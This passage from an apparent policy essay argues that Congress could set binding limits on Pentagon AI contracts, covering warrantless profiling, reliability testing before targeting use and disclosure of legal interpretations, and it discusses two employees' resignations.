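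Congress could regulate the contracts directly. It could forbid the Pentagon to spend money on using AI to profile Americans from purchased data without a warrant, or to use a model in targeting before independent tests have shown that it is reliable enough. It could also require the department to show congressional committees the legal interpretations it relies on. Such rules would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, so a developer would not lose work to a less scrupulous competitor. They would also meet the Pentagon's objection, because elected representatives would set the limits. The rules would have to cover the "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon reportedly used for its AI deals.

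None of this would have prevented every resignation. Mayrhofer, a pacifist, would have left under any terms. Kalinowski accepted that AI has a role in national security but thought there had been too little deliberation. A public vote on surveillance and autonomous weapons before the Pentagon bought anything would have given her more of it.
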